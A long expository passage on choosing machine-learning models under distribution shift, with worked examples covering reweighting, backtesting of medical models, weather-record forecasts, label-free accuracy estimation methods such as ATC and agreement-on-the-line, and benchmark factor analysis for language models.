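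A hospital choosing a model needs to know whether its own patients resemble the subset. Models with higher ID accuracy generally did better on the full set of X-rays, which came from a real institution. The subset came from a search, and no hospital is known to have patients like it. Salaudeen and colleagues found that it differed from the full set in some recorded traits, such as sex, race and certain conditions, but the differences they report are modest. For example, one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was present in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. Having slightly more patients with these conditions is not yet a reason for a hospital to reverse its ranking of the models.

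In the examples shown from the wildlife subset, the images left out show bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, while the images kept are infrared or show half-hidden bobcats. Somebody could collect new infrared images of half-hidden animals, without looking at any model's answers, and test whether the better-scoring models do worse on them. If they do, an ecologist with a night-time survey has good reason to distrust the usual ranking.

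Salaudeen and colleagues are right that a good average can hide harm. If a new model raises overall accuracy but does worse for patients with one disease, the hospital should know before it switches. They recommend using large subsets of this kind as separate tests, and related work argues that benchmarks are poor tests of robustness when higher past scores strongly predict higher scores under new conditions. For choosing a model, though, a subset found by search is best treated as tentative until checked on fresh images.

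### Warning signs to check

A developer can retrain the chosen model ten times with different seeds and test every version on the same few hundred labelled examples from the new setting. With 300 examples and an accuracy near 80%, chance alone would give equally good versions a standard deviation of at most about 2.3 points in accuracy. If the standard deviation is 6 points, most of the spread comes from real differences between the versions, and the old score can't be used to separate the good versions from the bad.

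A buyer who can't retrain models can compare those that tied on the old test by running them on the new examples. Developers should also record accuracy on the new examples throughout training. If it peaks and then falls while accuracy on the old test keeps rising, the later version does worse on the new examples despite its higher test score. Anyone who uses the new examples to pick a version needs further examples to estimate its accuracy, because the score that got it picked is likely to be too high (the winner's curse).

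**Subgroup reversals.** Before seeing any results, the chooser picks groups that matter for the job, such as hospitals, camera types or skin types. For each group, they plot each model's accuracy against its overall ID score and look for a falling line. The line may also change direction. Teney and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues in which accuracy on two subgroups was negatively related for models on one side of a turning point and positively related for those on the other.

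Small samples produce many false alarms. By Fisher's method, a correlation of −0.5 over 12 models has a 95% interval from −0.83 to 0.10, and someone who checks twenty groups will probably find a few negative correlations by chance. A group where better scores seem to predict worse results needs a second test on new examples.

**Stress-test failures.** D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. The first compares accuracy across groups. The second measures accuracy on data altered or collected in a chosen way, such as pixelated images or images from a new camera. The third changes one thing in an example and checks whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. They used this third kind to check whether a language model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking".

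The third kind would have exposed the problem in the ink example. Adding ink to pictures of 100 unmarked lesions changes none of model 1's answers, 30 of model 2's and 60 of model 3's. Ranking the three models from fewest changes to most gives the right order for the new clinic, which is the reverse of their order by old score. This test would not separate models 2, 4 and 5, which use ink equally, but the old score ranks them correctly.

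Such a test works only for a cue that somebody has thought of. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that AI systems can predict a patient's race from chest X-rays using features that people have not been able to see, so a tester can't erase them. When a misleading cue is invisible, the chooser has to rely on labelled examples from the new setting.

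## Choosing a model by its results on past sites and periods

Often nobody has collected labelled examples from the new setting yet. But someone choosing a model may have data from several earlier hospitals, cameras or years, and can use it to check how well each candidate performed when the site or date changed. How much this helps depends on how closely the next change resembles the earlier ones.

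### Three selection rules in DomainBed

A developer usually trains many versions of a model with different settings and keeps one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three rules for choosing which one to keep. Its software, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets, each divided into *domains*, such as photographs and sketches, or different wildlife cameras. The researchers left out each domain in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the one left out. They tried 20 random settings for each of nine training methods and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

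- In *training-domain validation*, the developer sets aside a fifth of the examples from each training domain, pools them and takes the version with the highest accuracy on the pool. This needs one training run per setting. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- In *leave-one-domain-out validation*, the developer trains several times with the same settings, leaving out a different training domain each time, and averages the accuracies on the domains left out. The settings with the best average win, and the developer retrains with them on all the training domains. With three training domains and 20 settings, that means 60 runs and then the retraining. It assumes that old and new domains are like random draws from one larger population of domains.
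- In *target-domain validation*, the developer takes the version with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the new domain. This again needs one run per setting, but also the labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 checks per method, one for each setting.

The table gives percentage accuracy on the hidden domains. Ordinary training minimises the average error on all the training examples. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is designed to find features on which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits, coloured so that the link between colour and label differs between domains.

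| Selection rule | Ordinary training, all seven datasets | Ordinary training, wildlife cameras | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 46.2 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Target-domain | 68.9 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM scores about the same as ordinary training when the model is chosen using validation data from the training domains, and almost 12 points higher when it is chosen using validation data from the target domain. A paper that reported only the second result would credit IRM with a gain that a developer couldn't get without target labels. This is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a training method incomplete if it lacks a selection rule. A method with adjustable settings can produce many models, and picking one requires an assumption about how the new domain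 relates to the old ones.

Leaving one domain out scores 3.2 points lower on average than training-domain validation, which is surprising because leaving a domain out seems the closest imitation of moving to a new site. About 2.5 of those points come from Colored MNIST, and the average gap on the other six datasets is only 0.8. Colored MNIST has three domains. With one hidden for testing and another left out, each trial run trains on a single domain and can't learn that the colour cue is unreliable. For someone with fifty cameras, the result is therefore weak evidence against leaving one domain out.

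Validating on target-domain labels raised the score by 5.5 points on the wildlife cameras. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this an unfair way to compare methods because it uses data from the domain that is supposed to be unseen. That objection doesn't apply to a buyer, who should use whatever target labels are available.

No special training method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) lists several later studies that also found no method consistently better, and suggests that different methods suit different shifts. Jiang and Teney resampled existing datasets to create many new ones with known kinds and amounts of shift, and trained models on each with five methods. They then trained a selector to predict, from a dataset's size and shifts, which methods would come within five points of the lowest error on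 the worst-served group. On unseen datasets, the selector's picks led to lower error than always using any one method. But the selector also relies on past results, and Jiang and Teney expect it to work only for shifts like those it was trained on.

### Taking the model from the most similar site

A hospital that can't train its own model may have several published ones to choose from. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, suggest choosing the one developed on patients whose average outcome is closest to that of the hospital's own patients. They tested this at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan, on patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They measured success by *calibration*, or how closely the predicted risks match what happens.

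A model moved from one hospital to another tended to be worse calibrated the more the two hospitals' average outcomes differed. The rank correlation was 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Each hospital appears in several of the comparisons, so these correlations are less certain than they look. They also concern only the accuracy of the predicted risk levels, and a badly calibrated model may still rank patients correctly. Still, a model that passes a test at one outside hospital may have passed because that hospital's patients happened to resemble those at the original hospital.

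### Reweighting an old test

If two sites differ only in their mix of inputs, the chooser can correct the old result. *Importance weighting* counts each test example by

weight = share of such examples in use / share of such examples in the test.

In the first section's day-and-night example, each day image gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each night image gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Suppose the test had 1,000 images.

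| | Right by day, of 800 | Right by night, of 200 | Plain score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 760 | 120 | 88% | (760 × 0.375 + 120 × 3.5) / 1,000 = 70.5% |
| Classifier B | 720 | 160 | 88% | (720 × 0.375 + 160 × 3.5) / 1,000 = 83% |

Applying the weights changes the result from a tie to B's true lead of 12.5 points, and requires no labelled images from the reserve. The chooser only needs to know what share of the reserve's images were taken at night, which the timestamps show.

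The correction fails if accuracy within a group changes. Suppose most animals in the reserve pass beyond the reach of the infrared lamp, and B's accuracy at night falls from 80% to 55% while A's stays at 60%. B's real accuracy in the reserve is then 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 55 = 65.5%, so A is better by 5 points. The weighted score still puts B ahead by 12.5 points because it uses the accuracies from the old test.

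Large weights also make the score noisier. A common measure of this is the effective number of examples,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here the effective number is 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²), or about 390, so the 1,000 weighted images give about as precise an estimate as 390 unweighted ones. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the standard error of B's lead is about 3 points, and the lead is still clear. But if only 20 of the 1,000 test images were taken at night, each would get a weight of 35 and the effective number would fall to about 41. The standard error of B's lead would then be about 10 points, and A would score higher roughly one time in ten. If the test had no night images, weighting could not make up for their absence.

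### Backtesting

The usual check for changes over time is a *backtest*. The analyst picks a past date, trains and chooses a model using only the data available then, and tests it on later data. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022), in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, did this for every date in several medical datasets, using their EMDOT software. For instance, a model trained on patients up to 2006 is tested on held-out patients from 2006 and on all patients from each later year.

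They compared the backtest with the standard practice of splitting patients from all years at random. The table shows results from the random split as AUROC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than for one who didn't.

| Model | Colon cancer, five-year survival | COVID-19, death |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.867 | 0.837 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.871 | 0.850 |
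| Neural network | 0.873 | 0.844 |

Logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, comes last for both diseases in the random split. In the backtest it also started last, but it overtook the other two once the models were about four years old for colon cancer and about seven months old for COVID-19. So a hospital that retrains its colon cancer model every year should prefer one of the complex models, and one that expects to keep the same model for a decade should prefer logistic regression. The random split can't show this change in ranking because its models train on patients from the same years as the test patients. For the same reason, its scores were mostly higher than those of any model a hospital could have had at the time.

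Backtests can also show how much history to train on. On the national COVID-19 data (941,140 patients), training on the last four months worked better than training on the full history. On a regional COVID-19 dataset (35,293 patients), the full history worked better because four months gave too few examples.

### How far back to count old results

The same trade-off applies to scoring a finished model. Last month's results are the most relevant but include few cases, while three years of results include many cases, some of them out of date. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, let the data decide. For a window of the last k periods, they show that the error of the average is at most

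bias(k) + noise(k).

The noise falls roughly as 1/√k. The bias is the largest difference between the model's present loss and its loss in any period in the window, so it can only grow as the window lengthens. (Loss is a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are.)

The bias is unknown because it depends on the present loss, which is what we are trying to estimate. Han and colleagues estimate the bias by comparing the long window's average with the averages of shorter windows. They count only the part of each difference that exceeds the two windows' combined noise as bias.

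In a simplified hypothetical example, a model's error rate was about 10% for a year, then about 20% for the last four months. Each monthly figure has noise of 4 percentage points.

| Window | Average error | Noise | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 21% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 months | 20% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 16 months | 12.5% | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The 16-month average differs from the 4-month average by 7.5 points. Noise in the two averages accounts for 1 + 2 = 3 points, which leaves 4.5 as bias. The four-month window has the lowest sum of bias and noise, so the estimate is 20%. Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of such an estimate is within a constant factor of the smallest possible sum of bias and noise.

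To choose among models, they apply the method to the difference between two models' losses, drop the worse model and continue as in a knockout tournament. Comparing models in pairs helps when a change in conditions affects both alike. If a wet season adds ten points to both error rates, each model's past error rate becomes misleading, but the gap between them doesn't change, so the evaluator can measure it over a long window.

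Their experiments compared the adaptive window with fixed ones. The figures are average regrets, measured in loss, so lower is better.

| Data | Adaptive | 1 period | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, small changes | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Simulated, large changes | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.539 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| Topics of research papers (thousandths) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
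| House prices in Dubai | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Han and colleagues call their adaptive method comparable to the best fixed window. That is a little generous for the paper topics, where the method's regret is about 40% higher than that of the 64-period window. But when changes were large, the 64-period window did more than seven times worse than the adaptive method, and people choosing a model seldom know beforehand which kind of data they have.

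A backtest can only include conditions that have already occurred. Zhou and colleagues found an example in lung cancer records. In 1988 the American cancer registry adopted a new set of codes for the extent of the disease, and models came to depend on them. In 2003 it dropped the codes, and models trained only on recent years suddenly did much worse. A backtest in 2000 couldn't have included that change, but it would have included the loss of an older set of codes by 1988. Models trained when those older codes were new had also deteriorated badly. An analyst who saw that could have asked what would happen if the current codes were lost too.

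### Forecasting record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather tests models in conditions outside their history. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, whereas physics-based models calculate forecasts from equations for the atmosphere. The AI models now often do better on average, but Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reported in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that physics-based models did better on record-breaking events. Tandon (2026) writes in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that the researchers examined thousands of record hot, cold and windy events from 2018 and 2020, and that the AI models underestimated both how often records occurred and how extreme they were.

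Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which complicates this result. The paper compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, on forecasts for 2022. A record was any value outside the 1979–2017 range for that place and month. The next table restates the paper's heat results as counts per 100 records that occurred, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

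| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues had scored only the cases in which a record occurred, so false alarms were not penalized and HRES generally scored best. Biegert and colleagues reproduced that result, then used a score that also counts false alarms. It penalizes a forecast one degree above the old record, when the temperature turns out one degree below it, three times as heavily as the reverse. On that score, HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer range. Biegert and colleagues also separated the information in the forecasts from errors in how often and how strongly each model predicts extremes, and found that the information was similar for all four models.

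The better model depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For every 100 heat records, HRES catches 26 more than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. HRES is the better of the two if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems likely for a heatwave warning and less likely for a routine staffing decision.

A single forecast is also a poor basis for comparison, because many AI models are built to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, while HRES calculates one possible outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) instead compares *ensembles*, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts that show the range of possible weather. It covers two AI systems, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, again for 2022. For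 record heat three days ahead, the AI systems' probabilities had 24% and 21% lower error than the physics-based ensemble's, measured by the Brier score (the average squared error of a probability). Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

The ranking depends partly on which temperature data the forecasts are scored against. ECMWF produces two standard reconstructions of past weather, an older one called ERA5 and the starting conditions of HRES. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES data, with 317,268 in both. The AI systems won clearly on the HRES data, to which their developers had adapted them, but results on ERA5 were mixed. They also won on measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by less. WeatherNext2's error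 for records three days ahead was 10% lower than the physics-based ensemble's.

The ensemble results for heat are hard to reconcile with a claim by one of Zhang's co-authors, quoted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in May 2026, that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The results cover a single year and don't include wind or cold, so the question is still open for those. They show that a model can forecast values beyond its historical record, at least when the new values are only somewhat more extreme. The records may also have been more familiar to the models than the name suggests, since Aurora's training data, for example, included 2018 to 2020.

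### Past skill in climate models

It takes decades to see whether a climate model was a good choice, so scientists have looked for ways to test the choice earlier. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, tested model selection using 17 models' simulations of the twentieth century. They ranked the models by their error in average temperature over 20 years, such as 1900–1919, then averaged the best ones and measured the error of that average over the next 20 years. They repeated this for every starting year and for groups of 1 to 16 models.

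For global temperature, the groups of models with the best past records did worse than random groups of the same size, and no group chosen this way beat the average of all 17 models. In Siberia, groups of two to five models did slightly better on average than the full set, but beat it in only 62% of the test periods. On average, 62% of the eight best models in one period dropped out of the top eight in the next. Random ranking would make 53% drop out, so past rank was of no use here. With ten-year periods, 46% dropped out, slightly fewer than with random ranking.

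Reifen and Toumi suspect that different processes dominate at different times, so a model that handles sea ice well would do best in one period and a model that handles the tropics well would do best in another. Their test covers only average temperatures and can't include the stronger warming of the coming decades. The models' developers also already knew the twentieth-century record, and their knowledge of it may have hidden real differences in skill.

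Climate scientists have another test for that, which treats one model's future as the truth:

1. Take one of the 17 models and pretend that its simulated twentieth century is the observed climate and its simulated twenty-first century is what will happen.
2. Rank the other 16 by how closely they match its twentieth century.
3. Check whether the top-ranked models also come closest to its twenty-first century, and calculate the regret of picking the first.
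4. Repeat with each of the other models as the truth.

Reifen and Toumi cite 2007 work by Whetton and colleagues that applied this approach, known as the perfect model assumption, to patterns of regional change. With Reifen and Toumi's 17 models, it gives 17 complete futures to test against instead of none. But climate models share errors, and Reifen and Toumi found signs of this in their 17, especially for Europe and Siberia. If two models share a mistake about clouds, each will predict the other's future well, and past skill will look like a better guide than it is. The test also misses any process that every model leaves out, though that process may affect the real climate.

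## Estimating performance without labels from the new setting

An ecologist who puts cameras in a new reserve soon has thousands of photographs, but identifying the animals in them may take months. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled examples. Someone choosing between several models has labelled examples from the old setting but only unlabelled ones from the new setting, and wants to rank the models or find out which reach a pass mark.

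### Why no method works for every shift

In a hypothetical example, program A diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever, and program B diagnoses flu in everyone. An old clinic tested 1,000 patients for flu, 400 of whom had a fever. At a new clinic, 520 of 1,000 patients have a fever, but nobody has tested these patients for flu. Fevers of all kinds may be more common there, with a patient at a given temperature as likely to have flu as at the old clinic (covariate shift). Or flu may be more common and cause fever as often as at the old clinic (label shift).

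| | Old clinic | New clinic, more fevers of all kinds | New clinic, more flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 400 | 520 | 520 |
| Of these, patients with flu | 300 | 390 | 480 |
| Patients without a fever | 600 | 480 | 480 |
| Of these, patients with flu | 200 | 160 | 320 |
| Accuracy of A | 70% | 71% | 64% |
| Accuracy of B | 50% | 55% | 80% |

The unlabelled data are the same in both versions of the new clinic, so any method has to give the same answer for both. But A is better by 16 points in one version and B by 16 points in the other.

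Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between inputs and labels. Someone who knows that the shift is purely a covariate shift, or purely a label shift, can get the right accuracy by reweighting the old test data. Otherwise, every method depends on an assumption that can't be fully checked with the unlabelled data.

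### Counting low-confidence answers

A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. Average confidence is the simplest estimate of accuracy, but neural networks tend to be overconfident. Garg and colleagues' method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), only compares confidence with a cut-off:

1. Measure the model's error rate on old examples that it wasn't trained on, say 10%.
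2. Find the confidence level that 10% of those examples fall below.
3. Count the new examples that fall below the same level. If 22% do, the predicted accuracy is 78%.

The examples below the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as there are as many of them as there are errors. Garg and colleagues got their best results with a related measure of certainty that uses all the class probabilities. On natural shifts from ImageNet, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. Its estimates were off by much more, from 6.6 to 18.3 points, on four datasets where the new images showed subtypes of each class that were missing from the training images. The other methods they tested did even worse on those datasets.

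ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even when a classifier relies on some misleading features. Garg and colleagues proved this for a classifier that adds up a reliable feature and a spurious one, however often the spurious one is wrong. In their example, mistakes and answers below the threshold both occur only when the spurious feature points the wrong way, so their numbers rise together. The result requires the reliable feature to keep the same distribution. If its range shrinks, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

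A model may also be confidently wrong about nearly everything, for instance by labelling almost every photograph from a new camera "deer". Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore also measure how evenly a model's answers are spread over the classes. They put the model's probabilities in a table with a row for each image and a column for each class, and calculate the table's *nuclear norm*, which is high when the answers are both confident and varied. Of the 12 measures they compared, this was the most reliable overall, both for estimating one model's accuracy on several datasets and for ranking several models on one dataset. It remained reliable when some classes were moderately more common than others, but it could give an accurate model a low score in a reserve where nearly every animal is a deer.

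### Using agreement between models

The straight line that often relates accuracy before and after a shift would give the chooser every model's new accuracy, but fitting it takes new labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without them. They measured *agreement*, the share of examples on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. When neural networks' accuracies lay close to a line, the agreements between pairs of them did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. The method has four steps:

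1. Measure each model's accuracy on the old labelled data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the old data and on the new data.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreements and fit a line. If the pairs don't lie close to it, don't trust the estimates.
4. Use the line to convert each model's old accuracy into a new one.

Suppose pairs of models that agree on 95% of the old images agree on 86% of the new ones, and pairs that agree on 90% of the old images agree on 77% of the new ones. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.4. A model with 93% accuracy on the old images should then have about 82% accuracy on the new ones.

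A fuller version, which needs at least three models, also accounts for how much each model agrees with the others on the new data. The table compares its average error with ATC's, in percentage points.

| New data | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt set | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
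| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tumour patches | 0.26 | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.74 | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

A chooser could have seen the poor fits for tumour patches and wildlife cameras without any new labels, and this warning is the method's main advantage over ATC. But a tight agreement line can still have the wrong slope. Baek and colleagues say that errors are at most 2% where the pattern holds, yet their error on CIFAR-10.2 is almost twice that. They tested the slopes for six shifts with tight lines, and the agreement slope differed significantly from the accuracy slope only on CIFAR-10.2, which nobody could have seen without labels.

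The agreement line matches the accuracy line only for neural networks. Older kinds of classifier, such as random forests, often have an agreement line too, but it differs from their accuracy line. A developer with only one network can measure agreement between versions saved during its training. In two experiments, estimates made this way had average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points.

Pretrained models need more care because copies of one model tend to share mistakes. If they keep giving the same wrong answers after a shift, agreement hardly falls, and the method predicts that accuracy will hardly fall either. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned many copies of such models, varying one thing at a time. The agreement and accuracy lines matched reliably only when each copy started with a different random final layer. Changing the order of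 the training data, or giving each copy a different tenth of it, wasn't enough. For CLIP on artificially corrupted images, the average error was 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers and 37% with reordered data. For a model with 60% accuracy, a 15% error is 9 percentage points. On text tasks, the lines also matched for language models pretrained on different collections, so a buyer may be able to use published models for those tasks.

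*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that evidence taken only from the model under evaluation becomes unreliable under shift, and addresses biased outputs by adding a separate foundation model as a guide.

### Testing for a drop beyond a set margin

A buyer with a pass mark may only need to know that accuracy hasn't fallen too far. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) check this with a *non-inferiority test*, which assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin unless there is good evidence otherwise. They train a small second model on old labelled examples to estimate the chance that each answer is right, using confidence and similar signals. Then they compare the average estimate on old and new data. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

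Suppose the average estimate is 90% on 1,000 old images and 88% on 500 new ones, individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the buyer allows a drop of 5 points. The standard error of the difference is 1.1 points. The new average is 3 points, or 2.7 standard errors, above the minimum of 85%. The test at the usual 5% level requires about 1.6 standard errors, so the model passes. With only 100 new images, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the result would be inconclusive.

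The 5% risk covers only chance variation in the estimates. If the second model's estimates are too high on the new images, a bad model can pass however many images the buyer collects. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small new sample to correct the margin. If the estimates are 4 points too high on the new data and accurate on the old, the correction shrinks the margin from 5 points to 1, and the model no longer passes. With 100 labels, though, the 4-point correction would have a standard error of nearly 4 points.

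In tests on satellite images with a margin of zero and no such correction, the filter never passed a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, and it passed more than 80% of those whose accuracy had risen by more than 3 points. These figures come from nearly 29,000 comparisons, but they reuse 46 subsets of images and three copies of one model, so they are much weaker evidence than that many independent comparisons would be. The filter is meant for covariate shift and doesn't address label shift.

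### Changed people or broken records

A change in the data may come from a change in the people it describes or from a fault in how a company records them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the cause matters for a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may be losing interest, or a database fault may be replacing their activity with zeros.

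Reweighting gives more weight to old subscribers who listened little. That is right if listening habits have changed, but after a database fault it treats active listeners as likely to leave. *Optimal transport* matches the new records to old ones with as little total change as possible and keeps the old labels. This method makes sense if only the records have changed, but it misses a real loss of interest.

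Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Reweighting | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity set to zero for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each of the two methods was accurate for one cause but worse than assuming no change for the other. When both causes were present, assuming no change was better than either method.

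They copy the known faults onto the old labelled data, for instance by deleting the same share of ages, and then reweight using only the features that the faults did not affect. When some subscriber data were missing, this method's estimates of the model's accuracy were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for reweighting, 6.3 for transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. But assuming no change gave slightly better estimates of the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing data.

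The task was easier in the experiments than it would be in practice, because Leest and colleagues added the faults themselves and specified them for the method. When four faults occurred together, errors grew as the researchers specified fewer of them. In a twelve-week illustration, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in a week when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled.

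### Errors in level and in ranking

The reported errors mostly concern the level of accuracy, and a method with a small error in level may still rank models badly.

| Method | What has to hold | Error in level | Use for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Low confidence stays as common as mistakes | About 1–5 points on most datasets, 7–18 with new kinds of object | Can change the old order |
| Agreement | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | 0.3–4 points with tight lines, about 5 without | Simple version keeps the old order |
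| Suitability filter | Estimated chances of being right stay accurate on average | Tests only for a drop beyond the margin | Doesn't rank |
| Reweighting | Labels keep their relation to recorded inputs | F1 error of 0.01 or 0.16, depending on the cause | Can change the old order |
| Transport | Labels stay the same while records change | F1 error of 0.05 or 0.41, depending on the cause | Can change the old order |
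| Copied faults and reweighting | The known faults and the unaffected features capture the shift | About 3 points of accuracy for subscribers with missing data | Not tested |

The simple agreement method uses the same rising line to estimate every model's new score from its old one, so the model with the best old score always ranks first in the estimates. For ranking, the method is useful only for checking whether the old order can be trusted.

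The agreement method's estimates were off by an average of 1.3 points on satellite images. If such errors are normal, centred on zero and independent between models, the estimates would put two models whose true scores differ by 2 points in the wrong order about 20% of the time. With an average error of 5.5 points, as on the tumour patches, they would reverse a 5-point difference about 30% of the time. Reversals are less likely if the method misjudges both models in the same direction.

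Baek and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.995 between estimated and true accuracy for one model tested on many kinds of corrupted image. This shows that the method can identify which corruptions reduce accuracy most, but it gives little guidance on choosing between models. Garg and colleagues' main experiments also kept the model fixed and varied the data.

### What a few new labels are worth

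When two models have similar accuracy, a small number of new labels can be enough to choose between them. Only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. In a task with two possible answers, such as whether a photograph contains an animal, these are exactly the images on which the models disagree, so the ecologist can run both models and label only those images.

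Suppose model A is 85% accurate in the new reserve and model B is 80% accurate. If only A is right on 10% of the images and only B is right on 5%, they disagree on 15%, and A wins two thirds of the disagreements. Let s be the share of images on which the models disagree and d the difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the ecologist needs about

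7.85 × (s/d)² labelled disagreements.

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the bell-curve values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. For a difference of 5 points:

| Only A right | Only B right | Images to run through both models | Images to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 220 | 15 |
| 10% | 5% | 471 | 71 |
| 15% | 10% | 785 | 196 |

In the middle case, testing the models on separate random samples would take about 900 labels per model. If the ecologist only wants to pick the better model and doesn't need a significant result, about 24 labelled disagreements give a 95% chance of picking A. With more than two possible answers, the models can give different wrong answers for the same image, and labelling those images doesn't help with the choice.

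Labelling the images on which the two models disagree shows the difference in their accuracy, but not how accurate either model is, because it leaves out the images on which they agree. Checking whether a model reaches a pass mark requires labels for a random sample of all the new images. With 250 labels and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

Evaluators can also use a labelled random sample to split a drop in accuracy by cause, as in the employment example from the first section. Cai and colleagues find the kinds of example common to both settings by training a classifier to tell old examples from new ones, then giving the most weight to those it cannot easily distinguish.

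## Choosing a language model by its benchmark scores

A firm looking for a language model can usually start from published test scores. It could choose by the average across all the tests or by the score on the test that sounds closest to its own work. The second option is better only if that test provides information that the average lacks. Researchers have found that many published tests provide less of this information than their names suggest.

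### The general factor

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The simplest explanation is that every score mixes one shared ability with something particular to the test. With scores in standard deviations from the average,

score = loading × general ability + remainder,

where the *loading* is the correlation between the test and the general ability. If the remainders are unrelated, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. *Factor analysis* works backwards from the correlations to the loadings, and estimates how many shared abilities, or *factors*, the correlations require.

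If there is only one factor, an average of many tests is usually a better screen than any single test, however relevant that test sounds. Suppose the firm's job has a loading of 0.8. One test with a loading of 0.9 correlates at 0.72 with performance on the job. When twelve such tests are averaged, their remainders mostly cancel out, so the average correlates at 0.99 with general ability and at 0.79 with performance on the job.

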